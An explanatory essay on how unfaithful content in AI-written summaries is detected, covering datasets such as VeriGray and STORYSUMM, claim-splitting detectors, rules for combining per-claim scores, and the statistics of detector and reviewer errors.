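Under the strict rule that only the source counts, Fabricated and Out-Dependent sentences are both unsupported. Proving that a sentence is Fabricated is even harder than proving that the source doesn't support it, because the support must also be missing from everything known about the world. The annotators searched the web for support, and had to cite a reliable page whenever they labelled a sentence Out-Dependent. Anyone can use that page to confirm the fact that was missing from the source, but no page can show that a fact is missing everywhere.

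For a Fabricated sentence, they had to quote evidence from the source and explain their reasoning. This evidence can be a passage that resembles the claim but doesn't support it. In one article about the Masters golf tournament, players hit five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002. The summary said one golfer, Camilo Villegas, tied the record by hitting two. The passage about the five shots doesn't prove that the article never credits Villegas with a record, but it shows how the mistake probably arose, and few readers would keep looking for support.

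About 74% of the sentences were faithful, about 12% were Fabricated, about 3% were Contradicting, about 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. If we count Out-Dependent sentences as errors, only about one unfaithful sentence in eight contradicts its source. Most errors in this dataset therefore can't be exposed in the clearest way, which is to pair the claim with a passage that refutes it.

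The rates vary widely between models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, a share that only DeepSeek-V3 matched. A reader who wants only the source's contents would therefore object to GPT-5's summaries much more often than the 6% suggests.

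Ding and colleagues also tested detectors on VeriGray. On sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful, the best detector was GPT-5 with access to web pages the annotators had collected. It caught 72% of the errors, and 75% of its flags were correct. DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21% of the errors, although 90% of its flags were correct. When general-purpose models had to choose among all the labels, their recall was low for Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. They mostly mistook Out-Dependent sentences for faithful ones, perhaps because they supplied the missing fact from memory. The web pages made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more precise but didn't help it find more of these sentences.

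The detectors were more reliable when support was easy to point to. Ding and colleagues separate sentences that closely restate the source from those a reader has to infer. GPT-5 with web pages put over 60% of the sentences in the first group, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

### When readers disagree about the words

One source in VeriGray describes a factory planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. The plan provoked protests in 2007, and the local government moved the factory elsewhere. According to the summary, the factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if "in 2007" gives the date of the protests, but not if it gives the date of the move. Two readers could therefore agree on the wording of both texts and still disagree about whether the sentence is faithful.

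The ambiguity can also lie in the source. An article about a Russian jet shot down near the Syrian border reports Turkey's position that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". In the summary, this becomes "Syrian airspace". That contradicts the article if "its" refers to Turkey, which seems the more natural reading. Ding and colleagues labelled the summary sentence Ambiguous because they saw another reading of the article that supports it. The annotators of an earlier dataset had all rejected the same sentence.

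A witness settles a dispute only if the checker reads it the same way as the person who found it. The formulas above assume that D and s each have one meaning, so we need a rule for sentences with several. One could call a sentence unfaithful if any reasonable reading is unfaithful, because some readers will take it that way. The reviewer then needs one such reading and the evidence against it. If the rule is that every reasonable reading must be unfaithful, she has to show this for each one, and a defender can challenge her case by suggesting another. Under either rule, people still have to agree on which readings are reasonable.

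Few sentences in VeriGray were labeled Ambiguous, so this problem affects fewer verdicts than missing support does. But two annotators with similar training produced the labels, and a more varied group of readers might find more ambiguity.

### Short witnesses that checkers miss

Checkers can overlook a witness even when it is short. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied this with scientific claims, not summaries. They gave language models evidence from clinical-trial reports, or from tables and charts in research papers, and asked whether it supported a claim. A claim usually has several parts that all have to be right, and two rules are available for judging it:

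- **Accept only if everything is supported:** for every part of the claim, some set of passages implies it. Otherwise, reject the claim.
- **Reject only if contradicted:** some set of passages implies that the claim is false. Otherwise, accept the claim.

Under the closed-world assumption, a checker rejects any claim the source doesn't support, while under the open-world assumption it rejects only claims the source contradicts. The source neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the library vote was unanimous, so the claim fails under the closed-world assumption and passes under the open-world one. A checker using the open-world assumption can back each correct rejection with passages that contradict the claim. The closed-world assumption matches the definition of a faithful summary, but it often requires a checker to reject a claim because support is missing.

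Liu and colleagues suspected that models follow neither rule and instead check only the most prominent part of a claim, accepting the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. Existing tests couldn't reveal this shortcut because their false claims were typically made by changing something prominent, such as a number, a trend or a name. A model that checked only that part would still reject them.

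They therefore built false claims in which the prominent part is right. GPT-5-mini started from a true claim and its evidence and wrote three layers of statements: five facts found directly in the evidence, three statements that each combined at least two of those facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of those statements. It then altered one statement in the upper two layers, kept the facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the altered statement. One of the researchers checked the 685 resulting claims and kept 583.

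One of their examples concerns a breast-cancer trial that admits only Japanese women with invasive, HER2-positive tumours larger than 2 cm. The false claim is that women with such tumours can join regardless of their ethnic background. The disease and tumour size are right, so a model that checks only those will accept the claim. GPT-5-mini was instructed to write claims that no single sentence could refute, but the rule about Japanese women refutes this one by itself. The formal definition also allows such cases. A model may therefore fail on these claims because it can't combine several passages, or because it never looks for the single passage that refutes the claim.

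The table gives the percentage of false claims that eight proprietary models rejected. The figure before the arrow is for ordinary false claims, and the figure after it is for the harder ones. The second column gives the percentage of true clinical claims that the models accepted.

| Model | True clinical claims accepted | Clinical text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
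| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
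| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the harder claims in all three domains. On clinical text, the drop ranged from about 5 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 14 for o4-mini. Some of the drops on tables were only 2 or 3 points, which is within the 3-point sampling error that Liu and colleagues report. A model can also have a high rejection rate because it tends to reject claims whether or not they are true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83% of the harder claims about charts but accepted only 53% of the true ones.

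Next, they gave the models some of the statements from the three layers along with the evidence. The directly stated facts brought no consistent improvement, which suggests that finding them wasn't the main difficulty. Adding the statements that combined those facts helped, and when the conclusions were added too, the models correctly judged nearly all the harder claims about clinical text and tables. The conclusions nearly give away the answer, but the improvement from the combined statements suggests that models can follow a chain of evidence they don't put together themselves.

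Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list the parts of each claim and accept it only if the evidence supported them all. Under these stricter instructions, it rejected more of the harder false claims but also more true ones. Training a small model on such examples had a similar effect. When the researchers rewrote some ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected them about as often as before, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

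These rates don't transfer directly to summaries, because a summarizer's mistakes aren't deliberately hidden behind correct details. But the same shortcut could easily affect how people check summaries. In "It unanimously approved the £2.1 million library budget", the approval and the amount are prominent and correct, and a checker who stops after confirming them will miss the error in "unanimously".

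### Supported sentences that mislead together

So far each error has been in a single claim. Now suppose a summary of the newspaper report reads: "Only seven of the council's nine members were present. The vote on parking charges was postponed to June." The source supports both sentences, but together they suggest that the council postponed the vote because two members were missing. The report gives no reason for the delay, and the same seven members approved the library budget at that meeting, so they were evidently able to vote.

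Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such problems in summaries made entirely of text copied from the source. They collected 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 systems, and found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them. One article about Mount Everest begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the top, then adds that they leave their rubbish behind. The next sentence begins "That's why" and introduces an Indian army expedition to collect the rubbish. One system kept the sentences about the failed climbers and the expedition but dropped the text between them, so its summary suggests that the army is going up to clean because climbers fail to reach the top.

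This error has a short witness, the sentence that the system dropped. A reviewer who checks each sentence separately will miss the error, because both sentences appear word for word in the article. She can catch it by treating "that's why" as a separate claim that the first fact explains the second, and checking whether the article supports that claim. A complete list of claims must therefore include the connections between sentences as well as their contents.

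Clear errors of this kind were fairly rare. In 3.9% of the summaries, a word such as "that" or "he" referred to something different than it did in the article, and in 1.1%, copied fragments combined to make a false connection. More often, a copied sentence depended on something the summary had left out, so readers couldn't tell who "he" was or what "but" was contrasting. Such a summary may be confusing without making any claim that the source doesn't support.

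Another 4.9% of the summaries misled readers in other ways, such as by giving a one-sided impression. These were the hardest to agree on. At least one of two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79. For the other 70, the evidence that convinced one annotator didn't convince the other, even after each had reviewed the cases that only the other had marked.

A reviewer can't consider all 2ⁿ combinations of n claims, but she can catch many false connections by checking each sentence against the one before it, because pronouns and words such as "but" usually connect neighbouring sentences. A misleading overall impression can't be traced to a pair of neighbouring sentences, so to judge it she has to compare the whole summary with the whole source.

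### When the source is a novel

Proving that something is absent from a source takes the most work when the source is a book. To avoid paying people to read novels, Kim and colleagues hired 14 who had already read them for pleasure. Checking five summaries of a familiar novel still took about 11 hours on average. The dataset covers 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books and cost $5,200.

Of the 205 unfaithful claims examined in detail, 37% were directly refuted by the text of the book. One summary, for example, mentioned a character's brief affair with a doctor, but the book states that the two are married. Another 50% took indirect reasoning to refute. For 107 claims in the full dataset, the readers could cite no evidence either way. One reader wrote that for claims about an author's style or intentions, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

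In part of their study, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge claims using only the passages that the human readers had quoted, then using the whole book. They scored the results with F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 100. On unfaithful claims, the model scored 26 with the quotations and 39 with the whole book. On faithful claims, it scored 68 with the quotations and 93 with the whole book. The quotations made sense to people who knew the story but often weren't enough for a model that had seen nothing else, so whether a passage is a good witness can depend on the checker. Even the best detector, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book, scored only 58 on unfaithful claims.

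Karpinska and colleagues measured how much of a book a checker needs. Their dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, with one true and one false claim in each pair. For a sample of 121 pairs, readers judged that 12.4% needed only one or two sentences to check, 39.7% needed a longer passage and 47.9% needed the whole book. People wrote these claims to test models, so the shares for ordinary summaries may differ. Six proprietary models labelled both claims correctly in 60% of the pairs that needed a sentence or two, 48% of those that needed a passage and 42% of those that needed the whole book. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

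NoCha's instructions tell a model to answer "true" if the whole statement is true and "false" if any part of it is false. They provide no third answer for statements that the book leaves open. The pairs are designed to avoid such statements, but a summary may well contain them.

In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected a true claim that a woman who disappeared in 1966 was pregnant with John's child, because the novel never explicitly names the father. But late in the book, John tells the woman's granddaughter that he is her grandfather, and that scene alone is enough to rebut the judgment that the claim lacked support.

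Such mistakes become common when a checker sees only part of the book. Karpinska and colleagues used a search program to pick the excerpts most relevant to each claim and gave only those to GPT-4o. With five excerpts, it rejected 90% of the false claims but accepted only 34% of the true ones. With fifty, it rejected 80% of the false claims and accepted 66% of the true ones. A true claim looks unsupported if the excerpts leave out the passage that supports it, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence that the checker has found real errors.

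These results come from models released by mid-2024. Newer models handle long texts better but still have limits. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on the plots and fictional worlds of novels, and on how much time passes in them. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about half the average length of the novels that Kim and colleagues used.

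## How does a detector turn checks of single claims into a verdict on the summary?

Most detectors split a summary into claims, score each claim against the source and combine the scores. A detector that follows the definition of a faithful summary flags the whole text if any claim is unsupported. Some detectors average the scores instead, which can hide an unsupported claim among supported ones. But under the stricter rule, even a detector that makes only a few mistakes per hundred claims will wrongly flag most long summaries that are faithful, and many of the long summaries it passes will still contain an error.

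### Five claims about a free trial

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a detector for texts that a language model writes from a given set of documents, including summaries. The source in their running example has four sentences, which state roughly the following:

1. Only the free-trial plan is eligible for the promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
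3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The detector takes a text based on this source through five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. It makes each claim self-contained, for example by replacing "it" with a name, while keeping negations, quantities and dates.
3. A program cuts the source into overlapping passages, so that it can search each one for evidence. The passages have two sentences each in this example and 25 in the experiments.
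4. A language model labels each claim against each passage, and the program merges the labels. The model then rereads the whole source to confirm or revise the merged label.
5. The program combines the final labels into one verdict.

The model that splits the summary into claims sees only the summary, not the source. If it saw the source, it might correct a false claim while copying it out, and the error would disappear before it could be checked. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for telling its splitter to preserve the original meaning.

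The table shows the result for a text with five claims.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Merged | Whole source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | contradicted | contradicted | unsupported | contradicted | contradicted |
| Verification is not required | contradicted | contradicted | unsupported | contradicted | contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | unsupported | supported | supported | supported | supported |
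| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

A claim's merged label is "contradicted" if any passage contradicts it. If none does, the label is "supported" if any passage supports the claim and "unsupported" otherwise. The fourth claim draws on sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no passage contains all three, so the detector finds the support only when it rereads the whole source. The summary passes only if all five claims end up supported, and this one fails because at least one does not.

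### The maximum over passages and the minimum over claims

When each check gives a 1 for support and a 0 otherwise, the definition of a faithful summary becomes a formula for a summary S with claims c and passages p:

faithful(S) = min over c of ( max over p of support(p, c) )

The maximum is 1 exactly when some passage supports the claim, and the minimum is 1 exactly when every claim has such a passage.

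The scores usually lie between 0 and 1. Many detectors get them from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary. The highest entailment scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so taking the minimum flags the third sentence, which the document doesn't support. When an NLI model was given the whole document and the whole summary at once, it estimated the probability of entailment at 0.91, so the error was visible only after the texts were split into sentences.

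The maximum shows whether the source supports a claim only if the passages include every part of the source that might be needed. A claim that rests on two distant sentences gets a low score against each one alone. *FIZZ* (2024) therefore rechecks some claims against several sentences at a time. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cut the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and use all 31 as passages, one of which is the entire document.

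Checking a claim against more passages also gives the detector more chances to find false support. Suppose the NLI model wrongly judges that a sentence supports an unsupported claim one time in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent, it will find false support for the claim somewhere in a 300-sentence source 26% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

The maximum of the support scores also does not account for contradictions. If one sentence supports a claim and a correction at the foot of the page withdraws it, the maximum is still high. HallDetect, Oukelmoun and colleagues' detector, addresses this by subtracting the highest contradiction score from the highest support score. The two scores may come from different passages.

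### What averaging does to one bad claim

SummaC gives each summary sentence its maximum score over the source sentences, then averages those scores across the summary. In the example above, the average of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 is 0.67. If the summary had 20 sentences and 19 of them scored 0.98, the average would be 0.93, even though the bad sentence would still score 0.04.

AlignScore, a detector from 2023, combines its scores in the same way. It cuts the source into pieces of about 350 tokens, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024). *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model that classifies single sentences as supported or not. A sentence counts as supported if any of its source documents supports it. When the researchers split sentences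 into smaller facts, they required support for every fact.

The table shows how these detectors and some later ones combine their checks.

| Detector | Over passages | Over claims or sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, by Laban and colleagues | maximum | average |
| AlignScore, as Wang and colleagues describe it | maximum | average |
| *MiniCheck* | maximum over documents | a separate verdict for each sentence |
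| *FIZZ* | maximum | minimum |
| HalluTree, by Oomen and colleagues | no single rule, since the method depends on the type of claim | every checked claim must be supported |
| RT4CHART, by Yu and colleagues | any contradiction counts first, then any support, then a check of the whole source | every claim must be supported |
| HallDetect, by Oukelmoun and colleagues | highest support minus highest contradiction | geometric mean, set to 0 if any claim scores 0 or less |

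*JointCQ* (2025) also applies the strict rule, in two stages. It labels a sentence as hallucinated if any of its claims is hallucinated, then labels the response as hallucinated if any of its sentences is.

Some detectors still average. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, reports the share of statements that are supported. Meshkov (2026) criticizes this approach in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*. In one of his examples, an AI system correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack but then recommends seeing a general practitioner, when the source calls for immediate hospitalization. Three of the four statements are supported, so the answer scores 0.75 and passes a threshold of 0.7. Even with a threshold of 0.8, a 50-claim summary could pass with ten unsupported claims.

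Meshkov replaces the average with a power mean, (average of wᵖ)^(1/p), where the w are the claims' scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the minimum score. The user can lower p to be stricter, for instance for medical advice than for a chatbot. This is a sensible way to grade an answer's quality, but only the minimum matches the definition of a faithful summary.

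HallDetect's geometric mean lies between the two. Oukelmoun and colleagues write that faithfulness behaves more like a conjunction than an average, and a claim with stronger evidence against it than for it flags the whole text. This rule works reliably for contradictions but not for unsupported additions, which have little evidence either way and so can score slightly above or below zero. Suppose 19 claims score 0.95 each. If the twentieth scores −0.02, the text gets the maximum hallucination score of 1. If it scores 0.02, the hallucination score is only 0.22, and the text passes because the threshold is 0.5.

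Laban and colleagues chose the average over the minimum. They tested both on six collections of summaries and measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. The average scored 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. Summaries usually had three sentences or fewer, so one bad sentence could still lower the average a lot. The minimum depends entirely on the lowest score, so one mistaken score can get a whole summary flagged. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore gave a correct claim about mountains "2,000 ft" high a score of 0.98, but only 0.02 when they removed the comma.

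### Claims that the splitter loses

Suppose an editor has corrected the claim about parking charges in the council summary, and "unanimously" is the only error left. A splitter might turn "It unanimously approved the £2.1 million library budget" into two claims, that the council approved the library budget and that the budget was £2.1 million, leaving out "unanimously". The source supports both claims, so the minimum is 1 and the summary passes. Later steps can't catch the error because they all work from the splitter's list.

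*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses three tests for a splitter, the tool that breaks a text into claims. One is coverage, which means the claims should capture everything in the text that can be verified. The claims should also follow from the text and make sense on their own without a change in meaning.

Researchers who checked splitters by hand found few lost claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses and found three missing. That is less than 1% of the claims, but if each came from a different response, a fifth of the responses were affected. For *VetScore* (2026), researchers examined 120 segments of answers to veterinary questions and found nothing missing, though 11 had other problems, including five where the splitter had slightly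 changed the meaning. Neither sample contained summaries, and neither shows whether splitters lose small qualifiers such as "unanimously" more often than whole statements.

Sometimes the splitter keeps a claim but leaves it joined to others. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model tended to accept such combined statements on evidence for only some of their parts. Splitting too finely can also repeat a claim in slightly different words, which *MedScore* (2025) points out can raise or lower a text's score. The repeated claim counts twice in an average, but it wouldn't affect a minimum if the detector judged both versions alike.

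Some systems skip claims on purpose. HalluTree drops opinions, judgements and unrelated common knowledge as "unverifiable", and JointCQ's evaluation counts unverifiable or failed items as free of hallucination. If a summary adds that the council's decision was wise, HalluTree may not check whether the source contains that opinion. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats such additions as errors, and one of its 14 types of hallucination is a value judgement that the source doesn't contain.

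It isn't certain that splitting is worth the cost. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting sentences into facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the researchers' own best model's by 1.4, and it multiplied the cost by two to four. Yu and colleagues' full pipeline caught 72% of unfaithful texts in one dataset, compared with 63% for a single prompt that covered the whole text. But the single prompt left out both the splitting and the passage-by-passage checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the splitting contributed.

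### "Its body is made of titanium"

A sentence that is clear in a summary can be impossible to check on its own. In Yin and colleagues' example, the source describes the Stellar Pro, a phone with a titanium body, and the Orbit Lite, a phone with an aluminium one. The summary names both phones, recommends "the former" for photography, and continues, "Its body is made of titanium." A checker needs the earlier sentences to work out that "its" refers to the Stellar Pro.

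If the summary had recommended the Orbit Lite, the sentence about titanium would be wrong. But a checker that received only this sentence could match it with the titanium body in the source and accept it. Taking the maximum over passages makes this problem worse, because a passage about any phone with a titanium body can support the sentence.

One remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it stands alone ("The Stellar Pro's body is made of titanium"). If a language model does the rewriting, the detector needs two calls per sentence instead of one, and the rewrite may introduce mistakes. Yin and colleagues instead trained a model to check each sentence together with all the preceding ones. On context-dependent sentences from summaries of council meetings, it achieved a macro F1 (the average of F1 over the possible labels) of 92.2, compared with 88.6 for a version trained and tested without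 the preceding sentences. The test set includes only sentences that four language models labeled the same way, so it probably contains fewer difficult cases than real summaries do.

*MiniCheck* found no benefit from rewriting claims, even though GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. The paper suggests that models can often guess what a pronoun refers to, but that rewriting should still matter in general.

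Neither remedy automatically covers connections between sentences, such as the false "that's why" in the Everest summary. A detector checks such a connection only if the splitter lists it as a claim or the checking model treats it as part of the sentence.

### Twenty chances for a false alarm

Even a complete list of self-contained claims doesn't make the verdict reliable, because the errors in the individual checks add up. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident in each of ten claims. Multiplying these figures gives 11% confidence in the whole response, which is the probability that all ten claims are right if errors are independent. Taking the minimum instead gives 80%, which is the confidence in the weakest claim alone.

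The same arithmetic applies to a detector's mistakes. All rates from here on are illustrative. Assume that the detector checks each claim separately and flags the summary if it flags any claim. Assume also that its mistakes on different claims are independent and that its false alarm rate is 5% per claim.

1. The detector passes a faithful claim with a probability of 0.95.
2. It passes a faithful summary of 20 claims only if it passes all 20, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.
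3. It therefore flags 64% of faithful 20-claim summaries.

Even a short text can contain more than twenty claims. *MiniCheck* cites a collection of biographies that are only 110 to 150 words long but each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. With that many claims, the detector would wrongly flag between 74% and 88% of error-free texts.

This helps explain why averaging can do better in tests. Suppose the same detector passes any 20-claim summary in which it accepts at least 80% of the claims, so it rejects a summary only if it flags at least five. It then wrongly rejects only 0.3% of faithful summaries. But if its recall is 70%, it also rejects only about 1% of summaries with exactly one unfaithful claim. Under the strict rule, it rejects 89% of those, though often because it wrongly flags another claim. A detector could also require stronger evidence for each flag as the number of claims grows,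 as statistical corrections for multiple tests do, but it would then miss more errors.

### What a pass is worth

To find out how far a reader can trust a verdict, we also need to know how common errors are. Suppose 6% of claims are unfaithful, similar to the share of clear errors among GPT-5's sentences in VeriGray. Keep the recall on errors at 70% and the false alarm rate at 5%. In 10,000 claims, the detector's verdicts are then:

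| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Faithful | 470 | 8,930 | 9,400 |
| Total | 890 | 9,110 | 10,000 |

Of the 890 flagged claims, 420 (47%) are unfaithful. A flagged claim is as likely to be unfaithful in a summary of five claims as in one of fifty, as long as the three rates stay the same.

Of the 9,110 claims that pass, 8,930 (98.02%) are faithful. A summary passes only if all its claims pass, and a passing summary is faithful only if all those claims are faithful. If errors are independent, the probability that a passing summary of n claims is faithful is 0.9802ⁿ.

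| Claims in the summary | Faithful before any check | Summaries that pass | Passing summaries that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 63% | 90% |
| 10 | 54% | 39% | 82% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% | 67% |
| 50 | 5% | 1% | 37% |

A pass is still informative, because it raises the probability that a 50-claim summary is faithful from 5% to 37%. But most 50-claim summaries that pass contain an error, and only one in a hundred passes.

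Reducing false alarms would hardly make a pass more reliable. If the detector never flagged a faithful claim, many more summaries would pass, but the probability that a passing 50-claim summary is faithful would rise only from 37% to 39%. Raising that probability to 90% would take a recall of about 97%. The detector also misses every error in the claims that the splitter loses, which lowers recall.

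### When errors come in clusters

Treating a detector's errors on different claims as independent is a strong assumption. If the detector's search misses one section of the source, every claim based on that section will look unsupported. If the detector misreads a table, it may misjudge every claim that depends on that table. The effect on the verdict depends on which errors occur together.

False alarms affect fewer faithful summaries when they cluster in the same ones. In the extreme case, the detector flags every claim in 5% of faithful summaries and none in the other 95%. The false-alarm rate per claim is still 5%, but the detector wrongly flags only 5% of faithful summaries, whatever their length.

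A pass is more reliable when the summarizer's own errors cluster in some summaries. Suppose half the claims are unfaithful in 12% of summaries and the rest have no errors, which keeps the overall rate of unfaithful claims at 6%. A 50-claim summary with clustered errors has about 25 of them and almost no chance of passing, so nearly every 50-claim summary that passes is faithful. Even with only five claims per summary, 99% of those that pass are faithful.

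Clustered misses have the opposite effect. Suppose errors are again scattered independently over the claims, but the detector either catches every error in a summary, which happens 70% of the time, or misses them all. This may happen, for example, if the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. At five claims, a summary that passes is still faithful about 90% of the time. At 50 claims, the figure is 12%, down from 37% with independent misses, because a summary with three errors is now as likely to pass as a summary with one.

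None of this changes the counts for the 10,000 claims, so a flagged claim is still unfaithful 47% of the time. A reader can interpret a flag on a claim without knowing the summary's length or how its errors cluster, but needs both to interpret a pass on the whole summary.

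## Can a human reviewer certify a summary?

A reviewer could certify a short summary by pairing every claim with a passage that supports it, but people rarely review summaries this way. They read the source, then the summary, and report what looks wrong. This exposes errors well but is much weaker evidence that there are none, even when several careful people agree. In one study, three reviewers passed 61 of 96 summaries, and further checking found errors in 25 of those.

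### Ninety-six summaries, checked three ways

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit and had three language models summarize each one. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a reviewer could read both in a few minutes. A summary counted as unfaithful if it misrepresented details of the story or added unsupported ones. Reviewers ignored commentary, such as a closing sentence about the bonds of friendship, so this standard is slightly looser than the strict rule.

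In a pilot, four workers from each of two freelance websites judged the summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of a website's four workers passed it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, and workers from Upwork passed 64%. When the researchers did the same task, they passed 45%.

They then compared three more careful methods. In the first, three Upwork workers who had passed a test exercise judged every sentence separately and explained in writing why they rejected any. If at least two rejected the same sentence, the summary counted as unfaithful. In the second, three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole and discussed disagreements until they settled on a verdict. This took about ten hours in total. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three other Upwork workers responded to each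 suggestion before giving an overall verdict.

To merge the results, the researchers accepted every error that the sentence reviewers or the experts had found. They went through the errors from the GPT-4 method by hand and discarded the invalid ones. The merged labels counted 60 summaries as unfaithful. (Some counts in the table follow from the percentages in the paper.)

| Method | Summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries caught | Caught by no other method |
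|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 61 (63.5%) | 35 of 60 | 2 |
| Experts | 53 (55%) | 43 of 60 | 4 |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 31 (32%) | 50 of 60 | 6 |
| Merged labels | 36 (37.5%) | 60 of 60 | |

Every method missed at least ten unfaithful summaries. Despite their experience and long discussions, the experts missed 11 that the sentence reviewers had caught.

Many of the missed errors are small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary has the same man do both. Only the reviewers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. The sentence reviewers also missed a larger error. In another story, the narrator keeps repeating that a woman's heart is his. He means it literally, and at the end he kills her and eats her heart, but one summary says he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. Anyone who has read the ending can immediately confirm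 this error once someone has noticed it.

### Why merging lowers the share of faithful summaries

If one reviewer passes a summary and another flags it with a valid witness, the summary counts as unfaithful, because the pass means only that the first reviewer found nothing. Combining the sentence reviewers' findings with the experts' could therefore only add unfaithful summaries, and it raised the number from 35 to 54. Adding the surviving errors from the GPT-4 method raised it to 60.

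A merged label can change from unfaithful to faithful only if someone examines a flag and rejects it. That happened often with the GPT-4 method, which flagged 65 summaries, 15 of them faithful according to the merged labels. The researchers trusted the other two groups' flags, so any mistakes in those flags remain in the merged labels.

Majority voting suits this task badly. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority vote catches it 22% of the time, whereas acting on any single flag catches it 66% of the time. But if each reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of faithful summaries, acting on any flag produces a false alarm rate of 27%, compared with 3% for a majority vote. It is better to check the evidence behind each flag than to count the flags, because one flag with valid evidence is enough to show that a summary is unfaithful, and all three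 reviewers could flag a faithful summary because of the same misreading.

The 36 summaries that passed these checks are still uncertified. The sentence reviewers had to explain only their rejections, so when they approved a sentence, they left no list of supporting passages for someone else to check.

The overlap between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries both missed. The experts caught 24 of the 35 summaries that the sentence reviewers had flagged, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the 43 they flagged would imply a total of about 63, slightly more than the 60 in the merged labels. But this assumes that errors that are hard for one group to spot are no harder than average for the other. Both groups probably miss subtle errors, which would make the true total higher.

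### What agreement between reviewers shows

The sentence reviewers agreed with each other almost perfectly. Their Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, was 0.85, where 0 means reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Subbiah and colleagues write that people typically treat labels with such high agreement as the truth, yet these labels missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

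High agreement between reviewers can go with more undetected errors, because kappa measures whether reviewers give the same verdicts, and reviewers who all overlook an error give the same verdict. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, about 6% of errors escape all three. If they all miss the same errors, the reviewers agree perfectly and 40% of errors escape.

Disagreement can be useful because it gives reviewers a reason to look again. The three experts initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries (kappa 0.27), but after discussion they had caught more unfaithful ones than the sentence reviewers. Their agreement was probably lower partly because people who judge a whole summary have more to disagree about than people who judge one sentence.

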